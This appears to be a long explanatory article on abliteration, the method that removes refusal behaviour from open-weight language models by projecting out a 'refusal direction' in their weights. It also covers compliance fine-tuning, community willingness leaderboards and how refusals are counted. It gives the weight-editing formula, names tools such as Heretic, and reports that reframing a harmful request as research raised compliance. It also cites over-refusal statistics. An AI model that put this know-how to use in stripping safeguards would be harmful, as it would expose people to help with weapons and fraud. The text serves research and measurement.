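# Measuring how willing AI models are to answer, and what removing refusals costs them

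## Refusal in open-weight models and how it is removed

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers train most open-weight chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Thousands of altered copies with the refusals removed also circulate. People call these copies "uncensored", or "abliterated" after one common way of making them. Community leaderboards rank them by willingness, meaning how readily a model attempts what a user asks, whatever the quality of the attempt. Researchers and hobbyists separately test whether a model still reasons, writes and gets its facts right as well as it did before its refusals were removed.

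*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. New uploads grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. In a separate count, which *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites, the researcher Sokhansanj found 8,608, with the top 5% of producers responsible for 60% of them. Those models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so models labeled "uncensored" still refuse some.

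### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model learns to refuse later, when they train it to act as an assistant. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes the usual sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good responses, which are refusals when the request is harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of pairs without the second model.

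Refusal makes up a small part of this training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for Olmo 3, a model with openly released training data. In that recipe, 60,330 of the 2.1 million supervised examples, or about 3%, come from the two safety collections. A model can learn to refuse from far fewer examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, on 256 safety examples containing bare statements of refusal. The model then complied with only 2% to 3% of the harmful prompts in two test sets.

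The model also complied with fewer than half of the harmless prompts that looked harmful. This over-refusal grew with the training data, and at 2,048 examples the model answered 16% of the harmless look-alikes in one set and 20% in the other. When the training examples gave reasons without a stock refusal, the model over-refused much less. At 256 of these examples, it answered 71% and 60% of the look-alikes, while its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% and 6%. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes working on the same trade-off by adding "borderline" prompts, which closely resemble harmful ones but deserve a helpful reply, and by tracking how often the model breaks policy against how often it wrongly refuses.

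None of this training has to erase what the model learned from its original text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) cites Jain and colleagues' suggestion that supervised fine-tuning steers behaviour and leaves the underlying representations largely unchanged, which would explain why refusal is so easy to remove. Developers can also withhold knowledge from the start by filtering the original training text. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models, especially for hazardous biosecurity material, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then taught the models to refuse as well, but removing those refusals does not restore the filtered text.

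### Who measures altered models, and why

A company that serves a model through its own website can monitor how people use it, change it or withdraw it. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter them in private and decide whether to run a safety filter alongside the model. OpenAI says in the model card that after release, determined attackers could train the refusals away, and the company could not add protections or revoke access.

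Many people who want fewer refusals have ordinary reasons. Young lists simulations in cognitive science, security testing, and studies of bias in models, and over-refusal gives everyone else a reason too. These users can choose from thousands of altered copies, usually described as answering everything and having lost nothing. They need to know whether a copy does answer everything and how much ability at ordinary tasks it has lost relative to the original model.

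Developers also want this measurement so they can estimate the risk of releasing a model's weights. That estimate has to cover the altered copies other people will make, so OpenAI built its own altered versions of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports refusal rates near 0% on unsafe prompts and maintained benchmark performance. The maintained performance matters as much as the low refusal rate. If the alteration had damaged the model, a poor score on a dangerous task might have reflected the damage, and the company would have underestimated what a more careful attacker could do.

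Outside auditors also separate capability from disposition. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI from CTC at West Point, treats capability as the most help a model could give and disposition as what determines how much of that help it gives. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Two of the models had their safety training deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Auditing of this kind is still new. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and describes research on safety tools specific to open-weight models as limited.

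### The refusal direction

The best-known way of removing refusals depends on how a model represents text internally. For each token, every layer of the network reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the model's activations. In the gpt-oss models, this list has 2,880 entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a 2,880-dimensional space. Many properties of a text appear to correspond to directions in that space, with a property more strongly present the further the arrow extends in its direction.

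Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a single direction in the activations that controls refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Erasing the direction from a model's activations made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, since changing one quantity switched the behaviour off and on. The researchers caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does when manipulated, and that what it represents inside the model might be closer to "harm" or "danger".

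The erasing is a projection, a standard operation in linear algebra. Let x be an activation and r the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The product rᵀx is a single number, the distance x extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of x that lies along r, and subtracting this part leaves the rest:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

Done this way, somebody has to intervene every time the model runs. The permanent version applies the same subtraction to the weights. If W is a matrix of weights whose output goes into the running list, the edited matrix is

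W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

For any input h, the new output W′h equals the old output Wh minus its component along r. Because r has length one, rᵀW′ is exactly zero, so the edited matrix can no longer write anything in that direction. This edit is called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". It removes one direction out of thousands and involves no training on new examples.

### Why deleting a direction can cost ability

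The projection removes everything along r, including any information unrelated to refusal. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and the model stores the running total of an arithmetic problem along a = (0.6, 0.8). A total of 5 gives the activation (3, 4). A later layer recovers the total by taking the dot product with a, which is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Removing the refusal direction changes the activation to (0, 4), so the same calculation gives 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 instead of 5.

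Removing r erased more than a third of the signal in a problem that had nothing to do with refusing. The share lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between r and the direction of the total, here 0.6² = 0.36. The loss would have been zero if the total lay along (0, 1), at a right angle to r, and complete if it lay along r itself.

Real models have many more dimensions than this. Two random directions in 2,880 dimensions are almost at right angles, and the average loss by the same rule would be 1/2,880, or about 0.03%. Abliteration would therefore do little damage if a model scattered its features at random. But models pack features together, partly by meaning, which is a reason to expect a larger loss.

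*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks store more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between them. In one case, five features shared a plane, arranged as a pentagon. Deleting the direction of one feature would remove about a tenth of the signal from each of its two neighbours and about two thirds from each of the two on the far side. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental overlap, which comes from lack of room, from overlap that arises because the concepts are related. The second kind is the greater worry when removing refusals, because a direction that marks harm or danger could plausibly lie close to those a model uses for caution or doubt, and an edit would then systematically disturb them too.

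*Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) found that the usual refusal direction overlaps with directions for coding, logic, mathematics and style, and that deleting it suppressed the first three nearly as strongly as the refusal content. This finding supports the paper's case for its own cleaner alternative, which is a reason for caution, and a weaker internal signal does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Arditi and colleagues saw little change on most benchmarks. The overlap is a reason to test for damage, but it is little help in predicting how much there will be.

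### How many directions refusal occupies

Later work has disputed the 2024 paper's claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to search for directions that control refusal while disturbing harmless answers as little as possible. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found that intervening on one direction can affect another at right angles to it, because later layers combine their inputs in non-linear ways. This weakens the reassurance offered by the two-dimensional example, since deleting a direction leaves a feature at right angles to it unchanged at that step, but later layers can still change the feature's effect.

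In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too vague to answer. The directions differed, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had almost the same effect of increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mostly changed how the refusal sounded. Removing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the kinds unrelated to safety. On a pooled set of prompts, however, removing the safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model, while removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds together reversed 70% to 87%. The high figures suggest that the eleven kinds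 have a large component in common, but the low ones are hard to reconcile with the near-disappearance of safety refusals in the other test.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, so a model talked out of refusing may still recognise the request as harmful. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) switched off one group of internal features in a Google Gemma model and cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every question about itself. Switching off a different group had roughly the opposite effect, although many of the lost refusals became evasions rather than answers. By contrast, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that deletion worked much less well without the first and strongest direction.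 Adding the second direction soon produced nonsense, and adding the third or fourth had no clear effect.

The evidence suggests that one dominant component controls most refusals in ordinary chat models and that smaller ones control particular kinds. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that deletion was less reliable, and damaged general ability more, in models that write out their reasoning before answering. An edited model may answer one class of request freely and still decline another, so its measured refusal rate depends on which requests the tester picks.

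### Fitted edits and compliance fine-tuning

Some newer methods avoid this dispute. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) sorts refusal-removal methods by whether they assume one direction, several, or none. Methods that assume none start with an objective, roughly that the model's internal outputs on harmful requests should come to resemble those on harmless requests, while its outputs on harmless requests stay the same. They then compute the change to the weights that best meets this objective. The two-dimensional picture no longer predicts what such an edit will damage, and the objective protects only the behaviour written into it.

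Young compared the two approaches on five pairs of older and newer models. Deleting directions left the newer model of a pair with between 1 percentage point (pp) less refusal than the older one and 37 pp more. With fitted edits, the range was from 26 pp less to 34 pp more. Each fitted result came from a single run, so the figures are rough, but they don't support the idea that one approach always works better on recent models.

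Compliance fine-tuning, the older method, trains the model further on examples of requests being answered, much as the developer trained it to refuse using examples of refusals. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which small amounts of data and computing power were enough to remove refusals. OpenAI used a variant on its own gpt-oss models, with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliant answers.

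The difference between abliteration and fine-tuning matters for measurement because fine-tuning can change more than refusals. Along with the willingness to answer, the model can pick up the tone and typical length of the training examples, and any errors or opinions in them. It can also forget skills the examples don't involve, or improve at ones they do. If an abliterated model does worse at arithmetic than its original, the edit is the only possible cause. If a fine-tuned model does worse, the cause may be the missing refusals or mediocre training data, and comparing it with the original cannot show which. Fitted edits are somewhere between the two, since they also adjust weights to meet a target but don't train the whole model on answers.

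### The standard tests

Studies of capability cost run the original and the altered model through the same public benchmarks and compare scores. These recur most often:

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects | Correct answers |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer a harder version of MMLU, with more options and more reasoning per question | Correct answers |
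| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics problems in several steps | Correct final numbers |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | Prompts with every instruction obeyed |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions | Functions that pass their tests |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite a popular misconception | Truthful answers |
| HarmBench | Respond to harmful requests | Requests the model carries out |

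Unlike on the other tests, a high score on HarmBench is bad for the developer who trained the refusals, but it is what someone removing them wants. Small differences on any of these tests may not be meaningful. HumanEval has 164 problems, so one problem changes the score by 0.6 pp. In Young's 2025 comparison, the standard error on GSM8K was between 1.2 and 1.4 pp, so a one-point drop there can't be distinguished from noise.

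## How community leaderboards score willingness

Standard benchmarks measure how well a model does the tasks it attempts. People who want to know whether a model will attempt a sensitive task often use community leaderboards. A prominent one is the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard on Hugging Face.

A single pseudonymous account, DontPlanToEnd, runs the *UGI-Leaderboard* and was still updating it and taking evaluation requests in mid-2026. The account had no public models at that time, so its owner was not openly competing for a place. The board's file history goes back to about March 2024. The board had 138 likes in June 2024 and about 1,800 two years later. A copy from around mid-2025 shows 675 saved changes and lists one contributor.

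### What the scores count

The maintainer keeps the test questions private. They currently cover dangerous activities, entertainment, and social and political controversy. The UGI score reflects how much sensitive information a model both has and gives. A model earns credit for a correct answer and none if it refuses or answers incorrectly.

W/10, the willingness score, measures how often a model openly refuses and whether it follows its instructions, which the board calls adherence. Adherence is included because a model can avoid a request without refusing it. W/10 doesn't measure whether answers are correct. The board also has a writing score and an intelligence score, NatInt ("natural intelligence"), which covers general knowledge outside the sensitive topics.

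### Knowing, answering and evading

Suppose a user asks how many people a certain country executed in a given year. One model may have learned the right figure in training but decline to give it. A small, very compliant model may give a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten. A third model may write three paragraphs on the history of the death penalty without giving a number.

None of these answers demonstrates knowledge, so none should earn credit for it, but they differ in willingness. The wrong figure does not lower the compliant model's W/10. The model that declined loses points on direct refusal, and the one that changed the subject loses points on adherence. A test that counted only open refusals would rate the evasive model as fully willing. The maintainer ran into the same problem when planning a political quiz for the board, and considered dropping the "neutral" option because some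 models might use it to avoid taking the quiz.

Willingness and knowledge are easy to confuse in a score that needs both. If every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer, then

share right = share attempted × share right among those attempted

Suppose two models each answer 45 out of 100 questions correctly. The first attempts 60 questions and gets 75% of them right, while the second attempts 90 and gets 50% right. Their scores are equal, but if removing refusals made them answer every question, and each kept its accuracy on the questions it used to refuse, the first would rise to 75 and the second only to 50.

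GLM-5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, appears to have the information but decline to give it. A user's post from 2026, *Someone should Heretic/Abliterate zai-org/GLM-5* (Heretic is an abliteration program), lists its W/10 as 0.8 and its UGI score as 54.56. The maintainer designed W/10 to show how far a user can push a model, so a model can score very low on it and still answer milder factual questions.

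The post also predicts that abliteration would raise GLM-5's UGI score to nearly 80, because W/10 and UGI scores have a correlation of 0.6 across the leaderboard. But the size of the predicted rise depends on how widely the two scores vary, as well as on their correlation. If the standard deviation were 10 for UGI scores and 2.5 for W/10 scores, each extra point of W/10 would correspond to 0.6 × 10/2.5 = 2.4 points of UGI, and GLM-5 would reach about 77. If UGI scores varied half as much, it would reach about 66.

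Even if the slope is right, the prediction assumes that a pattern across different models shows what editing one of them would do. The willing models on the board may score well partly because they were trained on the relevant material, and an edit doesn't add that training. The post's author acknowledges that the prediction is an extrapolation. Only testing the edited model could show how much of GLM-5's missing score was due to refusals and how much to missing knowledge.

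### How the scoring changed

The present columns date from a redesign, and older W/10 figures measure something different. In the second half of 2024, the board had roughly 65 questions and tasks in five subjects: activities people generally frown upon, internet knowledge, statistics on uncomfortable topics, offensive stories and jokes, and political or social controversy. The UGI score was the average of the five subject scores.

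W/10 used some of the same questions as the UGI score. In *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, the user Hampetiudo asked for a combined average. The maintainer explained that W/10 used the questions that best ranked models by willingness, while I/10, the intelligence score at the time, used those that best ranked them by intelligence. A single refusal could therefore lower more than one score. W/10 also fell when a model added an ethical disclaimer to its answer, so a model that answered correctly but then lectured the user could have a high UGI score and a low W/10.

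I/10 had a worse problem in how its questions were chosen. The board had almost no questions that models would not be tempted to refuse, so the maintainer picked the ones whose scores correlated most strongly with a model's parameter count. Late in 2024 the maintainer asked for advice in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, and a user called AphidHf objected that this selection was circular. Larger models do tend to be more capable, but picking questions because large models do well on them guarantees that large models will score well. This would give too much credit to large models that were not especially clever, and AphidHf named Grok and Falcon as examples.

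The maintainer agreed and promised a separate set of intelligence questions that models would have no reason to refuse. AphidHf had also suggested keeping the old questions and computing intelligence only over those a model answered. That removes the penalty for refusing but can leave very few answers to score. In AphidHf's example, a model refuses 62 of 65 questions and gets the other three right. Its accuracy is 100%, but three correct answers are consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 44%.

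The same plan replaced testing by hand with an automated system and dropped multiple-choice questions, which a model could get right by guessing. AphidHf defended multiple choice because one of the options could be a refusal to answer. A program could then count refusals, wrong answers and right answers from the same questions without interpreting any prose. The maintainer accepted that this would suit W/10, because it is hard to grade how willingly a model has written a short answer. But picking the right letter does not show that a model would write the answer out, which is what most users want.

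The maintainer also intended to test less heavily compressed copies. Hobbyists usually run quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits, and the 2024 board used copies with about four bits per weight. The maintainer first planned to move to eight, but by the end of the discussion favoured six as a compromise with file size. One participant posted MMLU results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which scored 65.2% at eight bits, 64.6% at four and 62.9% at three. Compressing that model to four bits therefore removed little of its knowledge. The maintainer thought it had little effect on willingness either, but gave no figures.

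Users had welcomed the new board by January 2025. In *The new leader is fantastic!*, SicariusSicariiStuff praised its new political test, and another user was pleased that favourite models ranked very high. Scores from before that month come from a different test, so a model's W/10 from 2024 cannot serve as the baseline for an altered copy tested later.

### With and without a system prompt

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model reads before the user's first message. In 2024 the maintainer ran most of the questions with a short system prompt that told the model to answer whatever the user asked. This was meant to test whether a model could be uncensored on request, without penalising it for failing to guess what the user wanted. The prompt helped most models, but a few, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, refused to follow it and became more restrictive, so the prompt itself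 caused some of their refusals.

By the end of that year, the maintainer had come to favor leaving the instruction out of the main score, so as to be "evaluating the model, not the system prompt". *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions* proposed calculating the UGI score without the instruction and giving two W/10 figures, one without it and one with it as a "what if". The maintainer thought they would have to halve the number of questions, because running each one both ways would double the work.

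These conditions measure different things, and neither is the true willingness of a model. One model might score 6 without the instruction and 9 with it, while another scores 7 both ways. The second would be more willing for someone who types a question into a fresh chat window, and the first for someone who routinely writes a system prompt. A model's rank can therefore depend on which kind of user the tester had in mind.

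The wording of the request matters as well as the system prompt. The article from CTC at West Point describes a pilot by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism in which changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content held constant. The maintainer also listed the model's settings and its chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turn from the model's, as possible reasons why users got different behaviour at home. A W/10 score describes a model under one set of these conditions, and a difference of a point or two between models may not hold under another.

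### How far apart two scores must be

The board gives no error bars, and in 2024 they would have been very wide. AphidHf noticed that the W/10 scores were all multiples of 10/11 and inferred that they came from only 11 questions. The count may not be exactly right, since another user in the discussion quoted a score of 8.5, which 11 equally weighted questions cannot produce. The maintainer replied that W/10 needed more questions but did not address the number.

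AphidHf recommended the Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a proportion that behaves sensibly in small samples. For 11 questions the 95% ranges are:

| W/10 | Questions passed | 95% range for W/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 7.4 to 10 |
| 9.1 | 10 | 6.2 to 9.8 |
| 8.2 | 9 | 5.2 to 9.5 |
| 7.3 | 8 | 4.3 to 9.0 |

AphidHf concluded that scores of 8.2, 9.1 and 10 were indistinguishable, and that a 7.3 could just be told apart from a 10. But 11 questions are too few to separate even those two scores at the usual threshold of one in twenty. A model that scores 10 passes every question, while one that scores 7.3 fails three. If the two were equally willing overall, each of those three questions would be equally likely to favour either model, so the chance that all three favour the same one would be 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. A model would have to fail six questions, scoring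 4.5, for that chance to fall below one in twenty.

The request for error bars puzzled the maintainer, who didn't see what there was to take a standard deviation of. The questions were not a random sample, every model got the same ones, and the settings were close to deterministic, so a model asked twice usually gave the same answer. AphidHf replied that if another version of the maintainer wrote a new set of questions on the same topics, a model that scored 9.1 on the old set might well score 10 on the new one.

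AphidHf has the stronger argument. Repeating a test with the same 11 questions shows that the procedure is stable, but users want to know how a model will treat their own requests. The score helps with that only to the extent that the questions are representative of those requests. The maintainer is right that the questions are not a random sample, but this makes the problem worse, because the Wilson interval accounts for chance in random sampling and not for bias in the choice of topics.

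Adding questions reduces the margin of error slowly. AphidHf estimated that a reliable first decimal place takes about 400 questions. That holds for a proportion between 0 and 1, but W/10 runs from 0 to 10, so 400 questions leave a margin of up to half a point either way. A score reliable to a tenth of a point could take nearly 40,000 questions, more than any hobbyist will write. Rounding the scores to whole numbers would be more honest, and readers would lose no information they could safely use.

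Even a longer test would not separate models at the top of the scale if they all passed everything. According to the post about GLM-5, modern abliteration can easily raise a model's W/10 to 10. If so, the score cannot rank the altered models that many visitors come to compare. AphidHf's remedy was to grade the questions by severity. The tester adds a harsher question on a topic if the least restricted model answers the harshest one, and a milder question if the most restricted model refuses the mildest.

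### Keeping the questions secret

The maintainer keeps the questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. Hugging Face's own leaderboard shows the risk of using public tests. According to the 2024 Tom's Hardware article *Chinese LLMs storm Hugging Face's chatbot benchmark leaderboard*, developers seeking a high rank tuned their models to that board's tests until the results lost much of their meaning. Hugging Face then replaced the tests, and some models, including newer variants of Meta's Llama, did far worse on the new ones.

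The temptation to train on a test's answers is at least as strong with community leaderboards. A hobbyist can make an altered copy of a model in an afternoon, and the post about GLM-5 openly presents the edit as a chance to publish a model that ranks first. If the questions were public, training on the answers would be the quickest way to get there, and the resulting model might be no more willing than before to answer other questions.

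Keeping the questions secret gives less protection against someone who submits many variants of a model and advertises the best, because this can work without knowing the questions. A model with an 80% chance of passing each question has about a one in twelve chance of passing all 11. If ten such variants pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 59%. The real figure would be lower, since variants of the same model would tend to fail the same questions. The slow pace of testing provides some defence.

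This protection leaves readers with almost no way to check the board. They cannot see whether a question is fair, whether the maintainer's reference answer is correct, or how often the program marks a good answer wrong because of its phrasing or counts an evasive reply as willing. In the late 2024 discussion, one user complained that Tiger Gemma v2 had a W/10 of 8.5 and UnslopNemo v2 had a 10, although UnslopNemo had been more restrictive in the user's own tests. The maintainer found the discrepancy hard to diagnose and could only suggest possible causes. Access to the questions and responses would have shown where the models lost points.

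Some other tests publish their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone who distrusts the labels can grade the responses again by another method. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* release, which covers over-refusal, includes raw responses from 26 models, with 150 sensitive but harmless prompts and 150 toxic ones for each model. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a hobbyist's comparison from August 2026 of 12 abliterated variants of one Google model, used 400 requests from HarmBench, had a judge model label the responses, and published them. The work took about 165 hours of computing on graphics cards over three and a half weeks, so one determined person can run and publish such a test. But anyone can train a model on the HarmBench requests, so a low refusal rate on them could come from the same sort of tuning that spoiled the Hugging Face board.

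Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for model makers to train for them, but it also prevents readers from checking the tester's work for mistakes. A leaderboard could reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions, with the models' responses, after a new set replaces it. Readers could then see how the responses were graded, and the current questions would stay secret. The maintainer could have done this with the January 2025 redesign, but their account still had no public datasets in mid-2026.

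### One person's time and taste

The maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, told BigHuggyD in *Is it just me* (2024) that there was no time to test hundreds of models, but that individual recommendations were welcome. Automation has since made testing faster, but a leaderboard that works by request still covers only the models that somebody thought worth requesting, so readers can't infer anything from a model's absence.

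Lack of time also affects the questions. The maintainer knew that one task on the 2024 board was unreliable because it used a single prompt, when several would have given steadier results. The fix had to wait for the next full update, since any change to the questions meant retesting every model. A shared project could divide this work, and its members could check one another's grading.

In that unreliable task, the model was given about 300 anime ratings from one user and had to predict the same user's ratings of other titles. In another task, the model wrote a short story, which the maintainer read and scored from 0 to 1. The maintainer then trained a statistical model on those scores, using 13 measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. It was meant to recognise writing that people like, but it learned only what the maintainer liked. The maintainer planned to stop scoring stories by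 hand in the redesign, but doubted that there was an unbiased way to measure a style's appeal.

The choice of sensitive topics is personal too, and it matters more for willingness. Countries differ in what people frown upon and in which subjects developers train their models to be careful about. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions about drugs and 30% of those about politics, while another does the reverse. On a test with twice as many drug questions as political ones, the first model scores 70% and the second 50%. If the test has twice as many political questions instead, the first scores 50% and the second 70%. The choice of topics also affects the scores of abliterated models, which may still refuse some kinds of request.

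### Combining the scores

The board's scores are public even though its questions are not, and other users have built their own rankings from them. The *UGI Index* reduces four of the columns to one number:

UGI Index = (3 × UGI + 2 × NatInt + Writing) × W/10

Its author calls this a personal rule of thumb for choosing a model to run on hardware at hand, and considers obedience to the user the most important quality. The formula carries out that preference very thoroughly, as two invented models show:

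| | UGI | NatInt | Writing | Weighted sum | W/10 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler model | 50 | 40 | 40 | 270 | 5 | 1,350 |
| More willing model | 35 | 25 | 30 | 185 | 9 | 1,665 |

The more willing model scores 23% higher on the index despite being worse at everything else. For the abler model, one more point of W/10 would add 270 to the index, while one more point of UGI would add 3 × 5 = 15. A point of willingness is therefore worth 18 points of sensitive knowledge. For the more willing model, the rate is about 7 to 1. Multiplying by willingness makes it count for more than any of the components weighted 3, 2 and 1, and by a different amount for each model, even though the weights suggest a fixed order of importance.

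Adding the scores together would have made the preference easier to see, because readers could look at the weight given to willingness and decide whether they agreed with it. If W/10 were put on a 100-point scale and given the same weight as NatInt, the more capable model would win narrowly, by 370 to 365, but if it were given the same weight as UGI, the more willing model would win by 455 to 420.

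Multiplying quality by willingness makes sense only for a user whose requests resemble the hidden test. If W/10 gave the share of a user's requests that a model attempts, and a refused request were worth nothing, the product would be the average value of a request. But W/10 comes from questions meant to provoke refusals, and many users rarely ask such questions. A model with a W/10 of 5 might attempt 98 of a particular user's next 100 requests, yet the formula would discard nearly half of the model's value to that user.

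The formula also penalizes refusals twice, because the UGI score already falls when a model declines to answer. Any uncertainty in W/10 carries over in full to the index. With 11 questions, changing one answer lowers a perfect score to 9.1 and the index by 9%, whatever the model's abilities. If an edit raised GLM-5's W/10 from 0.8 to 10 without teaching it anything, its index would be at least 12.5 times as high, provided its other scores did not fall.

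A different re-ranking of the same data, *UGI Leaderboard: Presets Edition* (2025), lets visitors set the weights themselves with nine sliders. The default preset is for role-play, where a compliant model is of little use if its writing is dull. It gives 25% to writing style, 15% to the balance of dialogue, 12% to textbook knowledge and only 5% to "Unbound", which, judging by its name, is the component closest to willingness. Visitors can also hide models that have a serious weakness in any area, which a weighted average can conceal. Willingness therefore hardly counts in the default ranking, although another ranking based on the same measurements multiplies everything by it.

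### A board that scores by hand

The UEI ("Uncensored Evil Intelligence") Leaderboard, inspired by UGI, tests only models that people can run themselves. Its maintainer grades answers to 25 private questions by hand, giving each answer up to four points in half-point steps. Half of the total score is for intelligence, split equally between knowledge and creativity. A quarter is for being uncensored, and the last quarter is for "evil", which rewards traits such as narcissism and sadism.

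Hand grading can catch an evasive or rambling answer that a program would pass, and the uncensored score deducts points for lectures and repetition. But the grader has to judge qualities such as wisdom and humour, and because the questions are private, nobody else can check whether the same answer would get the same mark a month later. The "evil" part also measures more than willingness, since a model can answer every question in a neutral tone.

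A refusal on this board often scores zero on every measure, including intelligence. A model that declines five of the 25 questions can therefore lose a fifth of the available intelligence points without getting any facts wrong. Removing its refusals may then raise its intelligence score even though it has learned nothing new.

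## What counts as a refusal

One person can grade 25 answers by hand, but researchers use programs to count refusals in larger tests. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young gave 1,322 prompts to each of 74 original and edited models, which produced 97,828 responses. Someone has to define a refusal before a program can count them. Researchers have used different definitions, so the same response can count as a refusal in one study and an answer in another.

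### Five responses to one request

Suppose a user asks for a rude poem about a named politician, and the developer has trained the model to decline such requests. The table shows five possible responses and how two common methods would label them. The first method, keyword matching, looks for stock phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, uses a list of 31 phrases from HarmBench, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The second method uses a judge model, which is another language model that reads the response and labels it according to a written rule. The rule used here comes from a test called SORRY-Bench.

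| Response | Keyword matching | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't write that." | Refusal | Refusal |
| "As an AI, I don't take sides", then a very rude poem | Refusal | Answer |
| A mild poem about politicians in general | Answer | Refusal |
| "Her voting record would make a fairer subject." | Answer | Refusal |
| An empty reply | Answer, unless the program has a special rule | Refusal |

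The two methods agree only on the outright no. Keyword matching finds two refusals in five responses and the judge finds four.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with a warning or an apology. Every other response counts as a refusal, including one that agrees to help but gives nothing useful. This rule suits a developer who wants to know whether a model gave harmful help. It is less suitable for measuring willingness, because it also counts a failure to understand the request as a refusal. When Xie and colleagues encoded their requests in Morse code, the share that Llama-3-70B fulfilled fell from 35% to about zero, and most models responded with nonsense. An edited model that could no longer write coherent text would also appear to be refusing.

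Other researchers avoid the problem by using more categories. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) sorts responses into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and failures, which include irrelevant or nonsensical output. The rude poem with a disclaimer would be a partial refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit from implicit non-compliance, which would distinguish the apology from the remark about the voting record. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge written instructions for classifying the cases that keyword matching handles worst. Under these instructions, on-topic responses with the usable details removed and deflections with no content are refusals, but requests for missing information are ambiguous.

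There is least agreement about whether an empty reply counts as a refusal. Heretic, the abliteration program, counts it as one when scoring its own edits. Young's study puts it in a separate class, "degenerate responses", along with looping and unreadable output. Degenerate responses made up at most 0.6% of the output of any original or main edited model, so the choice hardly affected that study's results, but it could matter a great deal for a badly damaged model.

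A measured refusal rate can depend heavily on which responses count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a set of biology prompts and placed each response on a five-step scale. Open refusals made up 29.1% of the responses. Adding deflections raised the figure to 30.2%, then adding replies without usable content raised it to 31.5%, and adding partial answers with caveats raised it to 47.3%. The paper defines its headline rate in two ways, once as open refusals plus replies without usable content and once as open refusals plus deflections. On the riskiest prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refuses 31% by the first definition and 42% by the second. Adding partial answers barely changed the models' ranking, however.

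### Checking the counters against people

Researchers test how well a program counts refusals by comparing its labels with those of human readers. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* did this with 200 responses from 32 models. The readers found 94 refusals. Keyword matching caught 53 of these and missed 41, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. It also flagged about four responses that were not refusals. Keyword matching would therefore have given a refusal rate of 28.5%, compared with the readers' 47%.

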